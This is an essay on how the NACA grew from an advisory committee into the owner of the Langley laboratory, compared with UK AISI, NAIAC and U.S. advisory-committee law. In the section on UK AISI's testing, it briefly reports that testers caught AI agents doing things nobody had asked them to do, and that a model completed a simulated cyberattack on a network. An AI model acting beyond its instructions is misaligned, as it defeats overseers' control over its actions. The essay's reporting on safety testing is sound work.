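In the 1920s Langley worked mainly on aerodynamics, the study of the forces that moving air exerts on wings, bodies and propellers. Its staff tested models in wind tunnels and full-size aircraft in flight. By 1925 they had 19 aircraft for flight tests, according to Defense Media Network. The wind tunnels made the laboratory famous, although the first was no better than those other countries already had.

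### How a wind tunnel test works, and why small models mislead

An engineer mounts a model in the tunnel on balances, which work much like weighing scales and measure lift, the upward force, and drag, the backward force. The engineer then tilts the model or alters its shape slightly and measures again. To apply the results to an aircraft, engineers convert each force into a coefficient by dividing it by the product of the wing area, half the air's density and the square of the air's speed. If the model and the aircraft had the same coefficients, a designer could work out the forces on the real wing from those on the small one.

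Often they do not. Air is slightly sticky, and its stickiness, or viscosity, affects a small object more than a large one. Air may break away from a small wing at an angle where it would still follow the surface of a large one, so the model loses lift too early. Engineers called this the scale effect, and they judge its size by the Reynolds number:

Re = ρVL/μ

Here ρ is the air's density, V its speed, μ its viscosity, and L a length such as the distance from the front of the wing to the back. At speeds well below that of sound, air flows in the same pattern around two objects of the same shape if their Reynolds numbers match.

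A wing that measures 2 metres from front to back and flies near the ground at 50 metres per second, about 110 miles per hour, has a Reynolds number of about 6.7 million. This assumes an air density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of about 0.000018 kilograms per metre per second. A 1/20-scale model measures 10 centimetres from front to back, so in the same air and at the same speed its Reynolds number is about 330,000, one twentieth of the aircraft's.

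Roland describes three ways to make up the difference. Engineers could run the air twenty times faster, but in this example that means about three times the speed of sound, which no tunnel of the 1920s could reach and at which air behaves quite differently. They could cool the air to make it less viscous, but that was also beyond the technology of the time. Or they could compress the air to 20 atmospheres, which makes it about twenty times as dense and hardly more viscous, so the small model's Reynolds number rises to 6.7 million again.

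### Tunnels that nobody else had

Langley's first wind tunnel, from 1920, had a test section five feet across and followed a European design. It ran at normal air pressure, as did all of the more than 20 tunnels operating worldwide by 1921, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Engineers already knew that results from such tunnels needed correcting for scale, but Roland writes that they could only guess at the correction. Langley could therefore do little that other laboratories could not.

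Max Munk, an aerodynamicist whom the NACA brought over from Germany, enclosed a whole wind tunnel in a steel tank 10.5 metres long that could hold air at 21 atmospheres. Engineers already understood the principle, but nobody had built such a tunnel. The variable-density tunnel began operating in October 1922, according to Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, and by the end of the decade other countries were building their own.

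The tunnel also had faults. Von Doenhoff and Abbott later reported that its air was quite turbulent and that its main wing tests were run at a Reynolds number of about 3 million, less than half that of the wing in the example above (*The Langley Two-Dimensional Low-Turbulence Pressure Tunnel*).

Propeller tips move so fast that the corrections for small models gave poor results. George Lewis, who directed the NACA's research, therefore asked Congress for a tunnel that could hold a full-size propeller. The propeller research tunnel was the largest in the world when it opened. Local power stations could not supply enough electricity for it, so the navy gave the NACA two surplus submarine engines to drive the fan. The figures below come from Roland and Hansen.

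| Tunnel | In use from | Test section | What engineers could test at realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel No. 1 | 1920 | 5 feet across | Very little, because of the scale effect |
| Variable-density tunnel | 1922 | 5 feet across | Small models of wings and aircraft, in compressed air |
| Propeller research tunnel | 1927 | 20 feet across | Full-size propellers, engines and aircraft bodies |
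| Full-scale tunnel | 1931 | 30 by 60 feet | Whole aircraft |

### The engine cowling

The propeller research tunnel produced the NACA's best-known result of the decade, which concerned cowlings, the metal covers that fit over an engine's cylinders. Many aircraft of the time used radial engines, whose cylinders stick out around the crankshaft like the spokes of a wheel. Designers left the cylinders exposed so that passing air would cool them, but this caused a great deal of drag. At Langley's first conference for manufacturers, in May 1926, someone Hansen could not identify asked how far a cowling could extend over the cylinders before the engine overheated.

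Fred Weick, who ran the tunnel, drew up ten designs, from an uncovered engine to a completely enclosed one. His team altered each cowling until the engine ran about as cool as an uncovered one, and only then measured the drag. The engine overheated at first in the complete cowling, so the team reshaped the openings where air entered and left, and added metal plates to direct air over the hottest parts.

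Weick (1928) published the first results in *Drag and Cooling with Various Forms of Cowling for a "Whirlwind" Engine*. An aircraft body with an uncovered engine had more than three times the drag it had with no engine and a rounded nose. The complete cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling did.

Langley then fitted the cowling to a Curtiss Hawk, an army biplane, and raised its top speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour, or 16%. With the cowling, a Lockheed Air Express went from 157 to 177 miles per hour, and in February 1929 it set a record for a nonstop flight from Los Angeles to New York.

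Popular accounts have overstated these gains. Defense Media Network's *NACA Beginnings* credits the cowling with cutting overall drag by as much as 60%. The power an aircraft needs rises with the cube of its speed, so with the same engine power a 60% cut would have taken the Hawk to about 160 miles per hour. Its actual speed fits a cut of about 36%. The 60% figure, which Roland also gives, probably describes only the engine and body in the tunnel, without the wings.

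The NACA was seeking money for its next tunnel when its Washington office publicly forecast that a cowling would cost about $25 per aircraft and could save the industry more than $5 million a year, more than Congress had given the NACA in its whole history. The cowling won the Collier Trophy, the main American aviation prize, for 1929. Hansen thinks it was more than a coincidence that John Victory, the NACA's secretary, was then treasurer of the association that awarded it.

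The cowling was not an entirely new idea. Britain's National Physical Laboratory had developed a simpler ring around the cylinders at about the same time, and the rival claims ended in patent suits. Each aircraft also needed its own version, and Hansen believes the cowling would have done much less for some other aircraft of the period. He still considers it a real achievement, because Langley's engineers had worked out a method that manufacturers could apply to their own designs.

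### The airfoil reports

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. Langley's engineers made families of airfoils that differed slightly in curve or thickness, tested them in the variable-density tunnel and published the measurements. A 1933 report covered 78 shapes and named each one with four digits, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*. The centre line of a NACA 2412 airfoil, for example, curves by up to 2% of the wing's front-to-back length, reaching that maximum four tenths of the way back. The airfoil's greatest thickness is 12% of the same length.

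Langley's wing tests let designers choose a wing from a catalogue and know in advance roughly how it would behave. Many American aircraft of the 1930s and the Second World War used these shapes, though there is no single figure for the benefit comparable to the cowling's 16%. Langley later built a tunnel with much smoother air, and its wing research led to the low-drag wing of the P-51 Mustang. Roland notes that some people doubted whether the wing accounted for the fighter's performance.

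### How Langley chose its topics and published its findings

Each project was meant to have a research authorization, a short form that explained the project's purpose and method and was signed by the chairman of the Executive Committee. *Engineer in Charge*, which NASA (2023) has put online, reproduces one from June 1930 for a study of why aircraft catch fire when they crash. The Society of Automotive Engineers had suggested the study in a letter two months earlier.

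Ideas for research came from government departments, Langley's own staff and outsiders, mostly manufacturers. The Executive Committee approved requests from the army and navy without question, unless somebody was already doing the work. Other ideas went first to a technical subcommittee of specialists. The NACA preferred general problems but met military requests of any kind.

Langley's engineers had more freedom than these rules suggest. The Washington office seldom turned down an idea that had survived discussion at the laboratory. The authorizations had vague titles such as "tests on wings" and stayed open as long as possible, so staff could fit almost any work under them. In the late 1930s Eastman Jacobs, a section head, had the young physicist Arthur Kantrowitz design a small supersonic tunnel, although the NACA's managers were wary of supersonic research. The two men also obtained $5,000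 to study atomic power for aircraft and used it to attempt nuclear fusion. Lewis came across the apparatus on a visit and immediately cancelled the project.

The NACA was much stricter about publication. An editorial committee checked each paper, and the author usually had to revise it several times. Lewis feared that one published mistake would damage the NACA's standing, and he sometimes held results back until the staff could check and extend them. The NACA issued early findings as technical notes and finished work as technical reports, which engineers in the United States and abroad could read.

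From 1931 a company could have the NACA test its design if no other laboratory had the equipment. The company had to supply the model and pay the estimated cost plus a 100% fee. The NACA kept the right to publish the results if it thought this served the national interest.

### Who used the results

The army and navy were Langley's main customers. One of its longest projects began after a series of crashes killed army airmen. For eight years from 1926, Langley's pilots flew aircraft through hard manoeuvres while instruments recorded the air pressure on the structure. The navy asked for help with the cowling of one of its fighters a week after the 1926 conference, before any manufacturer had made a formal request.

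Manufacturers still got much of the benefit. By the end of 1927 the NACA was sending them drawings of the proposed cowling and asking for comments, and in the 1930s they adopted it almost universally. Lewis once admitted that he could not think of a single problem in commercial aviation that did not apply to aviation as a whole. Langley could therefore easily serve both groups, and it is hard to say how much of its work was for either.

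Staff who left also took what they had learned with them. At least 37 professionals resigned between 1920 and 1931, and the professional staff did not reach 100 until 1930. *Engineer in Charge* traces the next jobs of 14 who left during the aviation boom of the late 1920s. Nine went to industry, four to universities and one to the military. The losses slowed some projects, but American aviation as a whole probably gained from them.

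### Why regulation went elsewhere

The NACA was content to leave licensing to the Commerce Department, but for a time it wanted a say in what every other part of the government did in aviation.

In May 1920 Representative F. C. Hicks introduced a bill to create an aviation bureau in the Commerce Department. The bill gave the bureau some power over the army's and navy's aircraft and research, and both services objected to civilian interference. Walcott, who chaired the NACA, tried to satisfy them by moving those powers to his own committee, where the services had seats. Other members softened his text over the summer. The revised bill would still have let the NACA review other departments' aircraft programmes and recommend that one department hand aircraft to another. Departments would also have had to give it information whenever it asked. Roland thinks Walcott's motives may have been innocent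 but that the result looked like a grab for power.

Colonel Thurman Bane, who ran the army's aviation engineering division at Dayton, protested in July 1920 that a body of scientists should not take on executive functions. The NACA, he wrote, would be giving up "the very enviable position of the critic" to become "the responsible party for aeronautics in this country". Bane had an interest in the outcome, since the NACA would have reviewed his programmes, among others. John Hayford, an engineer who had sat on the NACA since 1915 and had no such interest, gave much the same warning.

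The bill failed because few in Congress cared about it, but some manufacturers, and army officers who wanted a separate air force, saw the NACA as an obstacle. In June 1921 Senator William Borah proposed abolishing it. Several later aviation bills would have moved it into the Commerce Department or set up a board of manufacturers to advise on policy, so the NACA campaigned against them for years, even though it badly wanted an aviation law.

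By 1925 the NACA had grown tired of involvement in policy. Victory advised Walcott to say as little as possible about it and to concentrate on research. When a presidential board asked Joseph Ames, the chairman of the Executive Committee, about a separate air force, he replied that the question had never come before the NACA and that "we want to keep within our own fences". Roland calls this evasive at best, because members had been discussing the question since at least 1921.

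The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave regulation to the Commerce Department and left the NACA an independent research body, without the coordinating role that Walcott had wanted. The NACA is a possible model for keeping testing apart from regulation, but keeping the two apart was partly a political retreat. The separation probably helped Langley work with manufacturers, who could bring it a troubled design without putting a licence at risk.

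### Did the tunnels steer the research?

Roland's main criticism of Langley's research is that the engineers let their equipment determine what they studied. They had the best wind tunnels in the world, he argues, and "promptly lost sight of events outside those narrow chambers". Success in one tunnel also helped Langley get money for the next. Congress balked at the full-scale tunnel in 1928, when the estimated cost was almost $1 million, but approved the money the next year, after the cowling had become famous. That tunnel cost nearly three times as much as everything else the NACA had built at Langley in its first twelve years.

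Munk, who was very good at seeing which problems mattered, left after a bitter quarrel with Lewis. Lewis preferred steady improvement by teams. The NACA wrote in its annual report for 1925 that it saw no sign of any revolutionary principle that might transform aircraft.

Propulsion suffered most, but the tunnels were only part of the cause. After the First World War, before it had any remarkable tunnels, the NACA agreed to concentrate on aerodynamics and leave most engine research to the Bureau of Standards, partly because manufacturers already had engine laboratories. Langley still had 16 researchers working on engines in 1927, compared with 23 in aerodynamics. The tunnels may have done more harm later, by making it harder to notice that this division of work was out of date. In 1937 Ames told the government's budget office that the NACA needed no extra research money for more powerful engines.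 Two years later a special survey committee found a serious lack of engine research facilities in the country.

The NACA's worst failure concerned the jet engine. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the Bureau of Standards calculated, in a report the NACA published, that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power. He was right about that speed, but he also assumed that the machinery would have to be heavy. The NACA looked at the idea again in 1930 and gave it little support. In 1940, after Germany had flown a jet aircraft, a committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences still reported that gas turbines were too heavy for aircraft.

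Roland concludes that the NACA did no better and no worse on jet propulsion than other American institutions. The army and navy had asked the Bureau of Standards and the Academy about it, but never the NACA. But the NACA had claimed for years that it would foresee what aviation needed, and the military judged it by that claim. When General Henry Arnold, the head of army aviation, learned of German progress in 1941, the NACA set up a committee that helped to start jet development at three turbine companies. The army and navy then kept much of the later work secret from the NACA, which learned only through rumour that Bell Aircraft was building a jet.

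## Have other advisory bodies turned into laboratories?

The NACA's success alone cannot show whether advisory bodies often become laboratories or whether the NACA was lucky. Between 1909 and 1940, Britain and the United States created at least four similar bodies of scientists and engineers to advise the government on research with military uses. All four influenced work in laboratories, but none came to own one.

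| Body | Whom it advised | Who owned the laboratory | What became of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, Britain, 1909 | The Admiralty and the War Office | The National Physical Laboratory, then under the Royal Society | A new committee under the Air Ministry replaced it in 1920 |
| Naval Consulting Board, US, 1915 | The Secretary of the Navy | The navy | It faded away after the First World War |
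| National Research Council, US, 1916 | The government and the armed services | The army, for aeronautical work | It remained an adviser |
| National Defense Research Committee, US, 1940 | The President | Universities and companies, working on contract | It became part of a larger agency in 1941 |

### The British committee that the NACA copied

Britain, unlike the United States, already had a laboratory for its committee to use. Prime Minister Herbert Asquith announced the arrangement in the House of Commons on 5 May 1909, in a statement that Roland reprints. The Admiralty and the War Office would build airships and aeroplanes, and the National Physical Laboratory, at Teddington near London, would set up a special department for experiments. The committee would supervise those experiments and advise on scientific problems. Two weeks later the government told the House that the committee's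 function was "not to initiate, but to consider what is initiated elsewhere".

In practice the committee had more influence than that suggests. It could decide which problems the laboratory should work on, and it met ten times in its first year, including twice at Teddington and once at the works of the arms maker Vickers. Its chairman, Richard Glazebrook, was also the laboratory's director, so the committee hardly needed a laboratory of its own.

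The committee's influence therefore depended on arrangements that others could change. In 1918 the government moved the laboratory to a new Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. It also created an Air Ministry, which wanted its own scientific advice and got it from the Aeronautical Research Committee from 1920. The British committee had no buildings that might have helped it survive, whereas Congress had refused to abandon the NACA's buildings at Langley in 1919.

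### Three American bodies

In May 1915 Thomas Edison told a newspaper that the government should have a great research laboratory. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels liked the idea, made Edison head of a Naval Consulting Board, and asked eleven engineering and scientific societies to choose two members each. The board proposed a naval laboratory that would cost about $5 million. In August 1916 Congress voted $1 million towards it, in the same spending act that paid for Langley.

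Edison wanted the laboratory in his home state of New Jersey, with civilians in charge, while most of the board's other members preferred Annapolis, Maryland. Daniels postponed the decision during the war, and the navy eventually built the laboratory in Washington and put its own officers in command. Edison resigned. The Naval Research Laboratory opened in July 1923, three years after Langley, although Congress had given it more than ten times as much initial funding. The board had no part in running it. Much of the board's wartime work had been reviewing inventions sent in by the public. It received about 110,000, and one reached production before the war ended.

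The Naval Consulting Board came closest of the four to getting what it asked for, but the laboratory went to the department it had advised. Similarly, the Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute, on which NAIAC had advised.

The National Academy of Sciences, a private society with a federal charter, founded the National Research Council in 1916 to organise scientists for defence. The army preferred the council to the NACA for research on aviation, and soon put the scientists who had come to advise it under its own command. In 1917 the Signal Corps, which ran army aviation, created a science and research division and made Robert Millikan, a physicist and the council's vice-chairman, an army major to run it. In 1918 the army moved the division into a new aircraft bureau, and the division broke up after the armistice. The council survived on money from the Carnegie and Rockefeller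 foundations, which it spent largely on fellowships and committees.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had become the NACA's chairman in 1939, modeled the National Defense Research Committee on the NACA. He thought the armed services would need civilian scientists to develop new weapons. On 12 June 1940, two days before German troops entered Paris, he took a one-page plan for the committee to President Franklin Roosevelt, who approved it in about 15 minutes. Like the NACA, the committee would include both officers and civilian scientists and report directly to the President. Bush left out the laboratories because he had no time to build any and the universities already had the physicists he wanted.

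The committee signed contracts instead. The largest went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a radar laboratory, which opened in late 1940 and grew to almost 4,000 people. The laboratory started far faster than Langley did, but the committee did not own it. In 1941 Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency, also under Bush, where its main job was to recommend contracts. MIT closed the radar laboratory at the end of 1945. A few wartime laboratories found other sponsors, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which kept working for the navy.

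Bush's committee began by running a research programme and ended as an adviser, the reverse of what happened to the NACA. In each of the four cases, an existing organisation was ready to own the laboratory. Before 1915, the American departments and the Smithsonian had blocked one another's claims to an aeronautical laboratory, which may be why the NACA got its own.

### Was Britain's AI taskforce ever an advisory body?

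UK AISI looks like the closest match to the NACA in AI. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce with a chairman and a budget, and by November the government had made it a permanent institute that tests models. By that description, it became a testing body in seven months, while the NACA took five years.

The taskforce was never mainly advisory, however. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave the taskforce's purpose as speeding up Britain's capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This was an industrial aim as much as a safety one. The best evidence for an advisory role comes from Computer Weekly, which described the taskforce's job as advising the government on AI's risks and opportunities, but listed safety research first.

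By September 2023 its purpose was much clearer. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) defined its mission as building a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Its advisers sat on a separate board, whose first seven members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the technology secretary and the Prime Minister.

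This is close to Captain Chambers's 1912 plan, which had a laboratory at the centre and a council to advise it. The NACA put the committee first, with the laboratory under it.

The taskforce had almost no researchers at first, which could be an objection to calling it a laboratory, but it spent its early months hiring people and finding partners. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the whole department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. The partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. After eleven weeks the taskforce reported a team with 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth put the figure at 150 years and said the research team had tripled. Combined years of experience is a flattering measure, and it does not show how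 many people were on the team.

In November 2023 the UK government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its work. The institute took on testing and safety research, while DSIT kept the jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI. The taskforce's advisory board moved to the institute with the researchers. The government said the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

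The institute took its present name in 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, assured Parliament in a letter about the institute's work that the government still had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

### What UK AISI has to work with

UK AISI had far more money from the start than the NACA did. The Frontier AI Taskforce started with £100 million, while the NACA's $5,000 in 1915 would be worth roughly $160,000 today. The figures below come from the UK government, the taskforce, the AI Security Institute, DSIT's accounts (2026), and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

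| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million to start | £66 million a year, and another £120 million announced in October |
| Researchers | One in the department in June | More than 100 technical staff |
| Computing power | A promise of priority on public supercomputers | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion |
| Access to models | A pledge from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Agreements with the major developers |

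HM Treasury did not say over what period the institute would receive the extra £120 million. If it all came in one year, the money would nearly triple the institute's budget for that year. Spread over four years, it would increase the annual budget by a little under half. In 2023 the government had promised to fund the institute every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

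Its staff has also grown faster than Langley's did. Langley took six years to pass 100 employees, and UK AISI had that many technical staff within three. The £1.5 billion computing figure is the value of national supercomputers, among them Isambard-AI in Bristol, which UK AISI shares with other researchers and does not own. Priority on those machines lets its staff run large experiments, but the £1.5 billion is not money the institute can spend.

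Access to models is UK AISI's weakest resource, because developers grant it voluntarily. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was a first for an Anthropic model. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, people in Britain began to fear that only Washington would review frontier models.

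A fortnight later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had checked them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quoted an American official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic seemed to be complying but declined to comment, so it is uncertain how far the request explains its decision on Mythos 5.1.

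The British government lobbied against the restriction and announced on 12 October that UK AISI would keep its early access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was very confident about testing the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

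In 1909, staff at the National Physical Laboratory could build a model of any wing they wanted to study, and no foreign government had a say in it.

### What UK AISI has tested

By July 2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. Its first published results, in 2024, came from a baseline exercise on publicly available language models. The institute could have run such tests without special access.

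The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of testing. The clearest trend was in computer security. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. Some models also finished challenges that normally require ten years of experience. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* added that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the tests, although some had shown early signs of abilities linked to acting on their own. But by October 2026, Stan had reported that the institute's testers had caught AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, doing things nobody had asked them to do.

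The apprentice-level tasks were also becoming too easy to show much. In April 2026 UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The detail about the 32 steps comes from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI and so has a reason to publicise alarming results, but it is a specific claim about a published test. The government took the findings seriously enough to write an open letter to business leaders.

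In 2026, UK AISI also found that the length of cybersecurity task a model can finish without help had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. It found too that leading downloadable models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as models that can't be downloaded and were released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. Both findings matter to a government deciding how long it has to prepare, and an advisory committee without testers could not have produced either.

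In July the institute warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its view that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The argument is plausible, since a model with more computing power can work on a problem for longer and try more approaches, as a real attacker could. A testing body does have an obvious interest in making this argument. If the institute is right, its published scores are best read as minimum estimates that depend on how much computing the testers paid for.

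UK AISI also lets anyone use some of its tools for free, including Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point. Langley's catalogue of wing shapes spread in much the same way, by saving other engineers the work of making their own.

The institute now also does a good deal of advising. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham had it publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute would also publish details of new international standards before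 the next G20 meeting, and other countries could draw on its expertise. Because the institute had spent three years running tests, it could base its advice on its own measurements.

### How much the cases prove

Of the five historical bodies, only the NACA turned from an adviser into the owner of a laboratory. UK AISI is not a second case, because it was set up to do research.

One in five is not a usable estimate of the odds either, because the cases were not independent. The NACA copied the British committee, and Bush copied the NACA. The Naval Consulting Board and the National Research Council worked on the same war as the NACA, and Congress funded the navy's laboratory and the NACA's in a single law. The cases are also well known because they dealt with important weapons and employed famous scientists. A fair count would include the many committees that wrote reports and disbanded, but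 nobody has traced them all. Including them would almost certainly make the NACA look more unusual.

In these cases, though, the laboratory went to the body or department that had money of its own. Daniels's navy had the money in 1916, and the army had it in 1917. Bush's committee had plenty of money but chose to spend it in other people's laboratories. The NACA had a small appropriation of its own, while the British committee and the Naval Consulting Board could only ask a department to act.

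Alarm also played a part each time, whether over falling behind other countries in aviation, a war, or AI. It made governments spend quickly, and a government in a hurry tends to use an existing organisation or create a research unit directly. Britain created a unit directly in 2023 and did so again in October 2026, when the Treasury announced £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats.

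## Could an American advisory committee lawfully run a laboratory today?

An American advisory committee could lawfully run a laboratory today, but only if a statute or a presidential directive specifically gave it that power. This rule comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which Congress passed 14 years after the NACA disbanded. In 1915 Navy Secretary Daniels complained that the NACA's members were going beyond advice. Under FACA that would have been a legal objection, but the laboratory clause in the committee's founding act would have overcome it.

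*The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a guide for members of Congress, traces the law to worries that advisory committees had multiplied and that the public could not see how they worked. The government still reported 1,021 committees in fiscal 2023. Statutes required 58% of them, and presidential directives only 3%.

### What FACA requires

FACA is now chapter 10 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Congress renumbered its sections in December 2022, so older writing cites section 1008, for example, as section 9.

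Under section 1008, a committee cannot meet or do anything else until officials have filed its charter. This short document gives the committee's name, purpose and duties, the agency that supports it, its yearly cost in dollars and staff time, and how often it expects to meet. The section also allows only Congress, the President or the head of an agency to create a committee. An agency head must first consult the General Services Administration, which oversees federal committees, and publish a finding that the committee is in the public interest. These rules are less restrictive than the 1909 law that caused problems for President Taft's commission.

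Under section 1008, the government may use committees "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. Only the President or a federal officer can decide what to do about a committee's advice. If a committee has duties beyond advice, its charter must cite the authority for them, so Congress expected a few committees to have such duties.

A President could therefore put a committee in charge of a laboratory without a new law, but the arrangement would be fragile. Under section 1013, a committee that the President or an agency creates ends after two years unless one of them renews it, and each renewal lasts at most two more. Langley took almost four years to go from its first appropriation to its dedication. The President would also need money from Congress or from an agency willing to spend its own. A committee that Congress creates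 also ends after two years unless the law sets a different term.

Section 1004 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions it performs. Congress or the President sets this balance in the law or directive that creates a committee, while an agency that creates one must submit a plan for balancing its membership. Wilson's first appointments to the NACA included no manufacturers, which might have been hard to defend under this rule.

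Section 1009, *Advisory committee procedures* in the U.S. Code, opens meetings and most papers to the public. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and anyone interested may attend or send in a statement. The President or the head of the agency can close part of a meeting but must give reasons in writing. A federal officer must call or approve each meeting in advance and attend throughout, and may adjourn it.

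None of this applies to a committee made up entirely of federal employees. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named an AI task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Its announced members were the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). If the task force adds nobody from outside the government, it can probably meet in private, without a charter or a balanced membership.

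### What NAIAC may do

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), the government's panel of outside experts on AI, is the closest U.S. equivalent to the NACA of 1915. Congress provided for it in a January 2021 law (15 U.S.C. § 9414). Under the law, NAIAC advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office in the White House on thirteen subjects, from American competitiveness to legal rights, but it has no power to test models, run a facility or pay for research.

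The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) adds that NAIAC will function "solely as an advisory body". The Secretary of Commerce appoints between 9 and 35 unpaid members, who serve at the Secretary's discretion. NIST administers the committee, which costs about $750,000 a year and takes the time of two employees. That budget is more than four times the NACA's original allowance in today's money, but NIST holds the funds, which cover things like travel, meetings and contract support.

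Eleven of NAIAC's 23 members in May 2024 worked for companies, and another led a software trade association. Six were academics, and one came from the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. None was a serving federal official, whereas officials had made up most of the first NACA.

NAIAC can hold hearings and make recommendations. In March 2024 it heard two panels of experts on AI safety and concluded that the evidence behind AI evaluation was underdeveloped. It recommended that the government fund research through NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and other agencies.

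NAIAC gave its most relevant advice in December 2023, a month after NIST launched the institute. It wanted the institute to lead the critical research itself, with "hard funding" for full-time researchers, computing power and support staff. The institute was building a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups. NAIAC valued their voluntary help but thought sensitive work should not depend on it alone. As models for the institute, NAIAC listed the National Center for Atmospheric Research, with a budget of about $100 million a year, and ARPA-H, a federal health research agency with $2.6 billion.

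So an advisory committee, NAIAC, asked for something like a laboratory, but for another body to run. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the institute's successor, the Center, up to $10 million, a tenth of the smaller budget NAIAC had listed.

NAIAC has been quiet since early 2025. On 28 January 2025 its members voted for a draft report to the new Trump administration, with recommendations on ten areas of AI policy (Akin Gump, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues*, 2025). In July 2026 NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings, and NIST gave out members' names only on request. NIST was still inviting nominations, though, and suggested that the committee might advise on the administration's AI Action Plan.

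NAIAC's charter calls for at least two meetings a year, but a NIST official has to call or approve each one, so the members cannot revive the committee themselves. Congress exempted NAIAC from FACA's two-year limit, and its charter runs until September 2028. The exemption keeps the committee from expiring but doesn't ensure that it meets. Committees without that protection have fared worse. The health department closed 77 of its advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of the total, after closing two in fiscal 2024, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

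### What one clause would change

The two founding laws differ in a few lines.

| | NACA, 1915 | NAIAC, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Supervise and direct the scientific study of flight | Advise the President and a White House office |
| Experiments | Allowed in any laboratory that came under its direction | No provision |
| Money | $5,000 a year of its own, for five years | None of its own |
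| Required government seats | Seven of up to twelve | None |
| End date | None | None, but the charter needs renewing |

If Congress added a sentence to section 9414 letting NAIAC do research and run tests in any laboratory placed under its direction, that specific statutory provision would exempt the work from FACA's limit to advisory functions. The Commerce Department would have to rewrite the charter to cite the new authority.

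In practice, nothing else would change until a laboratory existed. The NACA had its clause for almost eighteen months before Congress voted any money for Langley. NAIAC would also need its own appropriation and the power to hire staff, since two NIST employees cannot run a testing programme. Congress could avoid some of that expense by moving the Center under NAIAC's direction.

Two of FACA's other rules would then cause trouble. Developers would be unlikely to show an unreleased model to a committee that normally meets in public, so officials would have to keep closing meetings and justifying it in writing. Under the charter, members with a conflict of interest also don't count toward a quorum, the minimum attendance needed to act. For tests of frontier models, that could exclude from the count many of the members who know most about them. Congress can exempt a committee from any or all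 of FACA's rules, and a law creating a working laboratory would probably have to include some exemptions.

### Bills to give the Center a legal basis

Congress has been more interested in strengthening the Center than in giving NAIAC a laboratory. The Center has no founding statute. Commerce Secretaries set it up and reshaped it, so a later Secretary could presumably reorganise it again.

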